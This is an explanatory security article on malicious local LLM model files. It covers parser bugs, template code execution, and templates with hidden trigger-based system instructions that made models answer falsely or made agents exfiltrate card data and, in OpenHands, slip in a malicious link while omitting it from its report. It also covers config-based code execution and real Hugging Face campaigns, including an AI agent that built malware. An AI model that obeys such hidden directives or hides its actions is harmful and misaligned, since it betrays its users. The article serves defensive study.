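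llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in a version from early 2026, says that volunteers maintain the project and asks for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. It tells users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment such as a sandbox". Untrusted models include any from unknown developers, which would cover many of the volunteer conversions that people download. But LM Studio and Ollama are popular because they let people run such a file in a few clicks or with one command, and few of those users are likely to set up a virtual machine first.

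On 11 January 2026, llama.cpp narrowed its definition of a vulnerability, adopting a change that ngxson (2026) proposed in *security*. The policy still covers memory errors in the GGUF parser, and the project published advisories for CVE-2026-27940 and CVE-2026-33298 two months later. It excludes attacks that only make the server stop working. A later page by an individual researcher, *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, says llama.cpp has since disabled private reporting and asks people to submit fixes publicly. That would let attackers see a flaw before most users have the patch.

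### Fuzzing, safer languages and isolation

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of damaged files and watching for crashes. The same researcher made 500 copies of a valid GGUF file of about 13 kilobytes, changing one to six random bytes in each. llama.cpp rejected most of them with a clear error message. One crash in the real loader came from a tensor too large for the computer to reserve memory for. The crash stopped the program but corrupted nothing.

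That result is better than Archibald's findings suggested in 2024, but 500 files is a very small test. Random changes are also unlikely to expose a flaw like CVE-2026-33298, where the advisory's example uses dimensions that make the tensor just over 2⁶⁴ bytes. A fuzzer that tries extreme values in the size fields would have a much better chance, and running one on every change to the parser would help developers catch incomplete fixes.

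Rewriting the parser in a memory-safe language would turn most heap overflows into crashes, but it wouldn't make the parser check the numbers in the file. The security company Rapid7 lists a 2026 flaw in Ollama's Go parser, CVE-2026-65315, that lets a GGUF file of less than 1 kilobyte crash the whole server. The parser reserves as much memory as the file specifies without comparing that amount with the file's length. A crash is far less serious than a stolen password, but it still interrupts everyone using the server. One use of `unsafe` is also enough to lose the language's memory protection, as happened in Bleeding Llama.

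Isolation limits the damage after a parser fails. llamafile, a program that packages llama.cpp with a model, sandboxes its server on Linux after startup. According to its documentation page, *Security*, an attacker who exploited a GGUF parser bug to take over the server could not open outgoing connections, change files or start other programs, but could still read files unless the user had turned on a further restriction. llamafile skips this sandbox whenever it uses a graphics processor, which the page calls "the common production case".

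A sandbox around all of Ollama would have done little against Bleeding Llama. The stolen conversations were already in the server's memory, and the attack sent them out through Ollama's normal upload feature, which a sandbox would have to allow for people who publish models. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* suggest a stronger defense, which is to first convert complex model inputs to a simple, safe format in a separate process. If Ollama had converted uploaded GGUF files in a separate process, the out-of-bounds read would not have exposed other users' messages.

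## Chat templates as a way to run code or redirect the model

Even a GGUF file with correct sizes, read by a parser without bugs, contains a program that a stranger may have written. This is the chat template. Here is a complete one for an imaginary model whose markers are the ordinary words START and END:

| Template | What the engine does |
|---|---|
| `{% for m in messages %}` | Repeats the next line for each message |
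| `START {{ m.role }} {{ m.content }} END` | Writes the sender's role and the message between the markers |
| `{% endfor %}` | Ends the repetition |
| `START assistant` | Opens the model's reply |

Suppose the system prompt is "Answer in one sentence." and the user asks "Where is Lima?" The engine goes through the two messages and produces this text:

`START system Answer in one sentence. END START user Where is Lima? END START assistant`

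The model then continues from the last word. Real templates use special tokens as markers and can run to hundreds of lines.

An attacker can write a chat template that breaks out of the template language and runs code on the computer. An attacker can also write one that stays within the language and changes what the model reads. A software update can stop the first attack but not the second.

### Templates that run code on the host

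Jinja2 is a Python library, and the dot in `m.role` can look up parts of any Python object that the template can reach. Every object links to its class, which leads to other classes that the program has loaded. A template can follow these links from a harmless value, such as an empty list, to a function that runs operating system commands.

Jinja2 includes a sandbox that prevents this by checking each look-up and function call and blocking those that reach into Python's internals. A stricter version also stops templates from changing the lists and dictionaries they receive. Ordinary chat templates still run, because loops, conditions and text operations still work. But developers have to choose the sandboxed version, and in two well-known cases they used the unsandboxed one.

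The first was llama-cpp-python. According to OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), the advisory for CVE-2024-34359, the library compared the template in a GGUF file with known formats. If none matched, it passed the file's template to Jinja2 without a sandbox. Any code in the template ran when the user sent a message. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it with a small Qwen model whose altered template created an empty file on the computer. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71. Version 0.2.72 fixed it.

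Hugging Face then looked for models that exploited the flaw. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covers more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 40% of which had a template. A search for suspicious text flagged about 70 models, but the only dangerous one was the researcher's own demonstration.

SGLang's developers made the same mistake in code for *reranking*, where a model sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 20 April 2026 and traced it to a function that sets up Jinja2 without a sandbox. If an operator loads a malicious GGUF model, a request to the reranking endpoint makes SGLang render the model's template, and the attacker's code runs with SGLang's permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.8. The US cybersecurity agency CISA classed exploitation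 as at the proof-of-concept stage on the day of publication, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026).

CERT/CC recommended the stricter sandbox but received no reply from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected, so 0.5.11 probably contains a fix.

Programs that render templates without Python avoid this weakness. llama.cpp has used its own C++ template engine since January 2026, according to the PyPI page for *ggufdoctor*, a tool that checks GGUF templates. Ollama uses the same engine for most templates. If a template closely resembles one that Ollama has its own version of, Ollama normally uses that version instead. JFrog confirms that a template written to exploit llama-cpp-python doesn't run code in Ollama or in patched versions of the library.

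### Templates that add hidden instructions

In July 2025, Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described GGUF templates that give the model instructions the user never sees. The later study by Fogel and colleagues defines the attack precisely. If T(m) is the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, the altered template T′ produces

T′(m) = h + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

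T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

where h is a hidden system message. In the Lima example, the text would begin with another block marked "system", ahead of the operator's own. Developers train models to give such blocks high priority, and the model can't tell who wrote them. A filter that checks the user's message finds nothing wrong with it, because the template adds the instruction afterwards.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the trigger. They asked each model 500 questions in each of these four combinations, which produced 36,000 answers in total.

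The first test used factual questions and the trigger "please answer precisely". When the phrase appeared, the template added an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, Llama 3.1 8B answered Sydney. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
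| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8 | 4.4 |
| Average of all eighteen | 89.6 | 14.8 |

Neither the trigger phrase alone nor the altered template alone had much effect. Accuracy changed by about 2 percentage points on average and by at most 6. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template gives the same output as the original, T′(m) = T(m), so any change with the altered template alone must come from how the tests ran.

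Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more fully. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well are easier to exploit, though they say their results don't prove a causal link. The two Mistral models showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3 4B still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

In the second test, the trigger "include references if relevant" made the template add an instruction to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models included a visible link in 90% of cases and a link hidden in an HTML comment in 81%. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% covers these two forms. When the link had to be encoded, the success rate was 67%. No model produced the link without the trigger.

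The team repeated both tests with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger present, accuracy on the factual questions was between 2.0% and 9.8% on every engine. This consistency is unsurprising because each engine runs the template in the file and gives the model much the same text.

### Agents that carry out the hidden instruction

A hidden instruction can do more damage when the model can use tools. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, in which an agent has a legitimate task and an attacker wants it to do something else. The trigger phrase was "Please complete this task carefully". The table shows the attacker's success rate in percent.

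| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9 | 3.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 7.0 | 15.8 |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's success rate without the trigger was at most 0.8%. The second benchmark supports the paper's claim that the attack reliably hijacks agents less strongly, because GPT-OSS often chose the attacker's tool without any hidden instruction, and Qwen3 mostly ignored the instruction.

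Fogel and colleagues examined failed attacks on Qwen3 in AgentDojo and found few explicit refusals. In 46% of them, the model reasoned only about the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. They conclude that Qwen3's resistance is a side effect of how it reasons rather than a safety feature, and that a more detailed instruction would probably work better.

The benchmarks include defences against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool results. One marks outside content so that the model can recognise it. This made almost no difference, because the template's instruction is not in that content. Another cut the attacker's success rate with Mistral from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

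The team also attacked two real agent programs in a closed test environment. For the first, browser-use, the trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on a shop's checkout page. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the team's server before completing the purchase. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the checkout. The second program, OpenHands, writes software. In all five trials where the user asked it to "make it production ready", it added a link to the attacker's script to the web application it was building, then described its changes to the user without mentioning the link. The samples are small, but they show that the victim can set off the backdoor during ordinary work.

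### The platforms' replies and possible defences

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of the altered GGUF files to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warnings. The scanners had nothing to detect because a template backdoor contains only ordinary text and conditional statements. The team removed the files after the test.

They had already reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied a week later that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system, but that it would consider the issue in future versions of the site. LM Studio replied the same day, saying that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

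Users can read a template, unlike a model's billions of weights. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, argues that anyone who reads one of these altered templates can find the added condition. But the change takes fewer than ten lines in a template with hundreds of others, and few people read them.

A template is easier to check when compared with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that shows every line that differs between two GGUF files. However, volunteers who convert models often change the templates for good reasons, such as working around a bug, and the tool flags those changes too.

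A survey on the ggufdoctor page checked 400 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories for such changes on 3 September 2026, with at most two repositories from each publisher. The tool could compare only 185 with their original model, and 26 of those (14%) produced different text for at least one test conversation. One of Qwen's own GGUF releases differed from Qwen's original. Of the other 215 repositories, 71 didn't name a base model and 59 named one that was no longer on the hub.

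ggufdoctor compares the text that the templates produce, so it ignores differences in the code that have no effect. But it uses only ten fixed conversations, and a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them would produce the expected text every time. Comparing the code itself would reveal such a backdoor, at the price of more false alarms.

A hub could also scan every template for suspicious combinations, such as a test for particular words in the user's message followed by a new system instruction. Fogel and colleagues say this would have caught their own files, although an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code.

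ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends that operators give the engine a reviewed template in a separate file, to use instead of the one in the GGUF file. They still have to find a template that matches the model's training.

Fogel and colleagues also wrote a template that marks the user's text as untrusted. Using it with a safety-oriented system prompt raised seven models' refusal rate for harmful requests by about 12 percentage points on average. This defense helps against users who try to bypass a model's safety training, but it does not protect against a malicious template.

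### Searches before November 2026

*Trust at Inference Time* (Hodgkinson, January 2026) covers about 156,000 GGUF models from Hugging Face. Hodgkinson, who works for the data company Splunk, used Splunk's software to remove duplicates, which left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. None looked malicious, and Hodgkinson called template poisoning "plausible but currently unexploited".

In a later audit, *Canary* analysed more than 130,000 templates without running them and flagged 24 as dangerous. Twenty contained code meant to escape the template language. This code would work only on a vulnerable template engine, and some of it would open a reverse shell. The other four ran no code but changed the conversation. One inserted a link and an instruction for the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

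The repository with that link had "test" in its name, so it may have been someone's experiment. The audit reported no false positives, but it checked for dangerous features, which don't show whether the publisher meant to harm anyone.

### The two campaigns that Malspark found

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts, and knew of no earlier public report of real attacks on Hugging Face using this method.

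The first account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the training to refuse harmful requests. Mir2k uploaded these models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, but each file contained a Windows program after its last tensor.

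The models still worked normally. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which would hide the program from a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with new ones containing an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. Mir2k replaced the templates again about nine hours later. According to ThreatRoundup, the first command searched one fixed folder for the model file, while the second searched all of the user's folders.

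The program, called ollie, is a *remote access trojan*, which lets an attacker control the victim's computer. It steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets, and can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

This attack relies on the user to connect the hidden program and the template, because neither can do harm alone. The delay also helped the attacker, because anyone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it, although checking the file's length would already have revealed the extra data.

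The second account, timdedid, targeted agents. On 21 and 22 November it published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, aimed at security professionals. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system directive instructing any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

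Fogel and colleagues had tested the same kind of attack on benchmarks, but this one may have failed often. It could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model called the tool correctly. The smallest models in the benchmark tests had about 8 billion weights, and attacks on one of them failed most of the time.

### What the scan could and couldn't find

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, examines a file's template and layout without running the model. To find added data, a scanner calculates where the last tensor ends and compares that with the file's length. In the 144-byte GGUF example from earlier, the tensor data starts at byte 128 and takes up 16 bytes. If that file were 5,000 bytes long, the last 4,856 bytes would not belong to the model. A few extra bytes can be ordinary padding, but padding would not explain an 11-megabyte program.

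According to ThreatRoundup, the scan covered 572,184 chat templates. It couldn't detect backdoored weights, and it left out private repositories, other hubs and anything its publisher had already deleted. It might also have missed a well-disguised template.

The earlier audit flagged 24 templates on the same hub, but Düzgün found only five malicious models. Some of the 24 may have disappeared by November, or Düzgün may have counted only models built to attack real users. The two totals don't show whether the problem is growing because they don't share a definition of a malicious template.

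The 2,428 downloads counted by 27 November don't support the claim of more than 2,400 victims in the headline of Düzgün's article. Download counts can include repeat downloads. The two Mir2k models also accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November contained the trojan without the instruction to start it. Later copies could infect users only if they ran the command on a Windows computer. 自由時報's *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, says the number of infected people is unknown.

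The figure isn't a firm upper limit either, although Faisal calls it one. Faisal's article gives a later count of 2,807, and a company that downloads a model once may share it with many employees.

### What the hubs did

By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, but people who had already downloaded the models still had the files.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert while the files were online. One reason may be the files' size, since the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's German news article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion weights, which take up about 5 GB even at 4.5 bits each. The timdedid models were much smaller, but instead of malware that an antivirus program could recognise, they contained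 a few sentences addressed to an agent.

A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's registry on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the copy's cryptographic digest matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, but didn't download the model. A hub could use the same comparison to block known malicious files at upload, though changing a single byte of a file would change its digest.

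gguf-radar can also rebuild a GGUF file without the added data and with a clean template, leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool, which had been public for only two days, and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation.

Safetensors repositories are vulnerable to part of this method. The format does not allow a program after the last tensor, but the engine still runs the chat template, which is stored in a separate file. The timdedid template could therefore have worked alongside a valid Safetensors file.

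## Configuration files and metadata that run code beside safe weights

Besides the weights and chat template, an engine reads `config.json`, the tokenizer's settings and sometimes Python code from a Safetensors repository. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to run an attacker's code through these additional files, even when the weights are harmless.

### How a repository supplies its own model code

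Developers sometimes release a model whose design no library supports yet. Transformers lets them put the missing code in the model's repository and refer to it in `config.json`. The entry, called `auto_map`, links one of the library's general loading classes to a class in a Python file:

`"auto_map": {"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_example.ExampleForCausalLM"}`

When a user loads the model with `from_pretrained`, the library's standard loading function, Transformers reads `config.json` and finds the entry. If the user has given permission, it downloads `modeling_example.py`, imports it, builds the network from the `ExampleForCausalLM` class, and then loads the weights. Malicious code in the Python file can therefore run before any weights are loaded.

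Users allow a model repository's code to run by turning on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. With the setting off, Transformers is supposed to run only its own code, whatever the repository contains. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* notes that companies base security policies on this restriction and that scanners search programs for code that turns the setting on.

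With the setting on, Transformers doesn't limit what the publisher's code can do, so a careful user has to read the Python files first and then load the exact revision they read. Reading one repository may not be enough, because an `auto_map` entry can point to code in a different repository, and the one the user inspects may contain no Python at all, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025).

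### Metadata that contains the name of a function

Some libraries didn't require the user's permission to run code from a model, because their developers didn't realise that loading one could do this. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three such libraries, all of which used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains.

Hydra's `instantiate` function builds an object from a text description that gives a target class and its arguments. A research library can therefore save a layer's type and sizes as text and rebuild the layer later. But `instantiate` also accepts the name of an ordinary function as the target, and calls it. If the target were `math.sqrt` and the argument 16, Hydra would calculate a square root. A text file can therefore trigger the same two steps that make pickle dangerous, importing something by name and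 calling it.

| Library | What it is for | Where the description came from | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Building speech, language and other models | `model_config.yaml`, packed in one archive with the weights | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting from series of measurements | `config.json`, beside Safetensors weights | 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
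| FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL) | Turning images into tokens | `config.json`, or the header of the Safetensors file itself | June 2025 (no CVE named) |

With FlexTok, the attacker's text could be inside the Safetensors file itself. The file's `__metadata__` field can hold only text strings, so FlexTok wrote its nested lists of settings as text in Python's notation and decoded the text on loading. The decoding function accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists, so this step ran no code. But FlexTok then passed the result to Hydra, which called whatever function the text specified.

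The Safetensors library worked as intended throughout, since it only checked the header and returned some text. A format's safety concerns one file and the code that reads it, while loading a model usually involves several files and several readers.

NeMo has the same gap in an older format. A `.nemo` file is an archive that contains a PyTorch checkpoint and a settings file. PyTorch's restricted loader should block an attack through the checkpoint's pickle, but NeMo passed the plain-text settings to Hydra without checking them. Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020. By January 2026, Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format, including NVIDIA's popular Parakeet models for speech recognition.

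Uni2TS read its weights only from Safetensors files. Hugging Face has a standard way for such libraries to store settings in `config.json`, which is normally safe because the values are plain numbers and text passed to a fixed class. It also lets a library register its own decoder for a particular setting, and Uni2TS registered one that called Hydra.

### Why checking the name is not enough

Hydra's developers responded with a warning in the documentation and a blocklist of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found the blocklist trivial to evade, because a Python program can reach a blocked function under another name through any library that has imported it. The documentation says that the list is incomplete and that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. When Unit 42 published its findings, no Hydra release included the blocklist yet.

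The same feature of Python can defeat an allowlist that checks only how a name starts. If NeMo accepted every name that starts with its own package, such a name could still refer to a function that runs commands, because some file in that package has imported Python's operating system functions. NVIDIA's fix therefore requires the name to start with an approved package, then imports the object and checks what it is, including which module it came from. NeMo repeats both checks for every target in the description, since one description can contain others.

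Salesforce added an allowlist with strict validation. Apple and EPFL also added a list of permitted classes and now tell users to load models only from sources they trust.

Unit 42 told the developers about the flaws in April 2025 and by December had found no malicious models that exploited them. It says models that use the three libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times in total. Nearly all of those downloads must be of NeMo models, because Unit 42 reports only hundreds of thousands for Salesforce's models and tens of thousands for the FlexTok ones.

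The number of other libraries with the problem is unknown. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Some of those may not be vulnerable, because a library can safely use Hydra for settings that its own developers wrote. The danger comes from passing Hydra text from a downloaded model. Palo Alto Networks sells the scanner that found the three flaws, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, but those libraries would be a sensible list for someone else to check. Hugging Face flags the functions that a pickle imports and makes them easy to read on its site, but it did not do the same for this metadata.

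### The field that chose a package to download

Transformers required the user's permission to run a publisher's code, but two flaws that became public in 2026 let publishers bypass this requirement. Pluto Security found the more serious one, CVE-2026-4372, by tracing the contents of `config.json` through the library.

Transformers has several versions of the code that calculates attention, and some run faster on particular graphics processors. Since March 2025, it has also been able to download other versions, called *kernels*, from Hugging Face. A kernel comes as a Python package, so importing it runs code. Running that code is reasonable when the user picks the package.

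The library recorded the choice in a setting called `_attn_implementation_internal`. The leading underscore marks the name as internal by convention, but Python doesn't enforce this. When Transformers read a model's `config.json`, it copied every field it didn't recognise into the object that holds the settings, so a publisher could fill in the internal setting. If the value looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded the package from there and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

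An attacker needed one repository containing a working model with an extra line in its configuration, and a second containing the malicious package. A victim who loaded the model with the ordinary command and default settings saw no warning and got a model that worked.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal field whenever it saved a configuration, and when it read one, it replaced the public version of the setting with the user's own choice. Neither measure removed the internal field from a downloaded file. Because saving strips the field, a legitimate configuration should rarely contain it, and Pluto Security advises users to search their downloaded `config.json` files for it.

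Since version 5.3.0, Transformers ignores this field and one similar field in a downloaded configuration. It also refuses to load a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection unless the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security criticises the first change for being a blocklist. The second matters more because it restricts kernel loading itself, so it would still apply if an attacker found another way to set the value.

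### How many people the kernel flaw exposed

Sources differ on which versions of Transformers CVE-2026-4372 affects. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security limits this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range is more credible because Transformers couldn't download kernels before version 4.50.0, and Pluto Security identifies the August 2025 code change that made the attack possible.

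A victim needed both packages, so downloads of the optional one, `kernels`, are the better guide to the scale of the problem. Pluto Security counted about 1.7 million of them in the roughly six months before the fix, less than 1% of the 232 million or so downloads it counted for the vulnerable versions. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeated the larger figure. Neither figure is a number of machines. Pluto Security may well be right that attackers most want the machines with `kernels`, which it describes as servers with graphics processors that hold cloud passwords and company data, but that doesn't make the larger figure relevant.

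Hugging Face fixed the flaw quickly, but the public warning was slow. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a site that collects reports about AI software. huntr's automated system wrongly closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so the company contacted Hugging Face separately. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. Its release notes listed "a security vulnerability" among routine kernel repairs, without a severity or CVE number. huntr's CVE record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Around that time, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

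Pluto Security proposed a severity score of 9.6, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8. The published score treats the attack as happening on the victim's machine rather than over a network. This is accurate for the moment of loading, but the file usually comes from a stranger on the internet.

### Permission taken from the downloaded file

The other flaw, CVE-2026-5241, affects how Transformers loads LightGlue, a model that matches points between two photographs. LightGlue's configuration contains the configuration of a second model, which Transformers also has to load. According to GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the library used the `trust_remote_code` value in the downloaded `config.json` to determine whether to run the publisher's code for this second model. A publisher could set that value to allow the code to run even if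 the user had refused permission.

The risk extends beyond the few people who need LightGlue. Transformers' general loading class, `AutoModel`, reads `config.json` to decide which kind of model to build, so a publisher can declare there that a repository contains a LightGlue model, whatever the repository's name.

The record, published on 3 June 2026, lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected, so someone who had upgraded to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw was still exposed to this one. The US agency CISA noted that a proof of concept existed. The flaw also affected companies that don't install Transformers themselves, because other products include it. Red Hat listed several of its AI products as affected, including container images for training models.

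In both flaws, Transformers let data from a stranger set an option that controls security. The person loading the model should decide which code may run, but it is convenient to treat that choice like the hundreds of settings a configuration file legitimately determines, such as the number of layers. A program can separate permissions from these settings by accepting only a fixed list of fields from the file and taking permissions only from the user.

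### The same result in vLLM and SGLang

Serving engines have defeated the setting too, usually by a different mistake. Their own code failed to pass on the user's refusal.

| Flaw | Engine | How the publisher's code ran with the setting off | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM | The configuration class for one NVIDIA model family followed `auto_map` without checking the setting | 0.11.1 |
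| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM | The start-up code followed `auto_map` without checking the setting | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | The code for two model families always reported that the user had given permission | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-7669 | SGLang | The engine loaded some tokenizers a second time with permission turned on | No fix named |

The vLLM advisories came out within four months of each other. GitLab's entry gives the earliest flaw a severity score of 7.1. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) gives the start-up flaw a score of 8.8 and says that an attacker can exploit it without sending the server a request, by influencing which model the operator loads. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) says that the flaw in the model files remained after both earlier fixes because they had repaired other parts of the program.

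That history suggests a weakness in the design. Transformers has a function that fetches a Python file from a repository and imports it, and vLLM called this function from several places, each of which needed its own check of the setting. Moving the check into the function that runs the code, much as Hugging Face did with kernels, would have prevented the first two flaws but not the third, in which vLLM's code for Nemotron and Kimi K2.5 models treated permission as granted when the user hadn't given it. To prevent that, vLLM would have to record the user's choice once and stop the code for individual models from overriding it.

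In SGLang, the mistake came from a change in the Transformers library. Version 5 returns a general tokenizer class when it has no specific one for a model. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7669* (2026), SGLang then reloaded the tokenizer with `trust_remote_code` on, without logging it. The malicious code would be in a tokenizer file, which `tokenizer_config.json` can refer to through its own `auto_map` entry. The record lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.9 as affected and says that the developers did not respond to the report. The vulnerability's severity score is only 5.6, largely because the attack was rated difficult, although the result is the same as in vLLM.

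Model hubs also load files from strangers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset used a remote-code loader and a template in the dataset's configuration to run code on one of the company's machines.

### An AI agent that published credential stealers

Attackers don't need any of these flaws if the victim runs the code willingly. Pluto Security cites the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which HiddenLayer exposed in spring 2026. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The repository contained a program that stole passwords, but victims had to start a script by hand, so there were presumably far fewer infections than downloads.

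On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign that used `auto_map`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. A new account had published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` that day, and it looked like a small fine-tuned Llama model. Its `config.json` pointed to the attacker's Python files, so loading the model with `trust_remote_code` on would run them.

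The repository also contained two pickle files with another copy of the code, and a chat template designed to escape Jinja2's sandbox and run code. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks those pickles, and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox that stops the escape. Users with up-to-date software and default settings were therefore safe from everything in the repository.

The code collected the program's environment variables, the access token for Kubernetes (a system that manages programs across many machines), and details of the computer and its graphics processors. It then uploaded everything as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a key included in the code. A company that watches for connections to unknown servers would have seen only traffic to a site its engineers use every day. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking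 uploads.

The code first ran on the machine the attacker had used to make it, fourteen seconds after the upload, and published that machine's secrets, including an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The leaked data also showed that ARTEX was operating a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

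The account then published nine malformed repositories that seem to have been tests of how a program loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, and under a new name, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`. Its code looked for folders and database settings that appear to belong to one particular model-serving platform, so the agent may have had a specific target.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found nothing in the two repositories set up to receive stolen data and knows of no outside victim. The code could still have run on a machine that blocked the upload.

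`mistral-7b-utterance` had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning on the page. Loading it with `trust_remote_code` on would have run the attacker's code before the program detected that the weights were missing.

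## Checking where a file came from and limiting what it can do

Users can check whether anyone has changed a model's files and who vouches for them. These checks give better evidence than a familiar name or a high download count, which are weak reasons to trust a model. Users can also limit the damage the files could do in case the checks miss something.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A *hash*, also called a cryptographic digest, identifies a file by its contents. SHA-256, the usual method for models, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whatever the file's size. The hash of the text "hello" starts with `2cf24dba`, and the hash of "Hello" starts with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file with the expected hash has exactly the expected bytes.

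A matching hash doesn't show who made the file, and it helps only if the user got the expected hash from somewhere the attacker couldn't change. If the file and its hash are on the same web page, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

A *digital signature* also identifies who vouches for the file. The publisher's software signs the hash with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. Users need to obtain the right public key only once to check every model signed with that private key. Checksums and signatures are checked separately. NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically when it downloads a model, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to verify the signature themselves with another tool.

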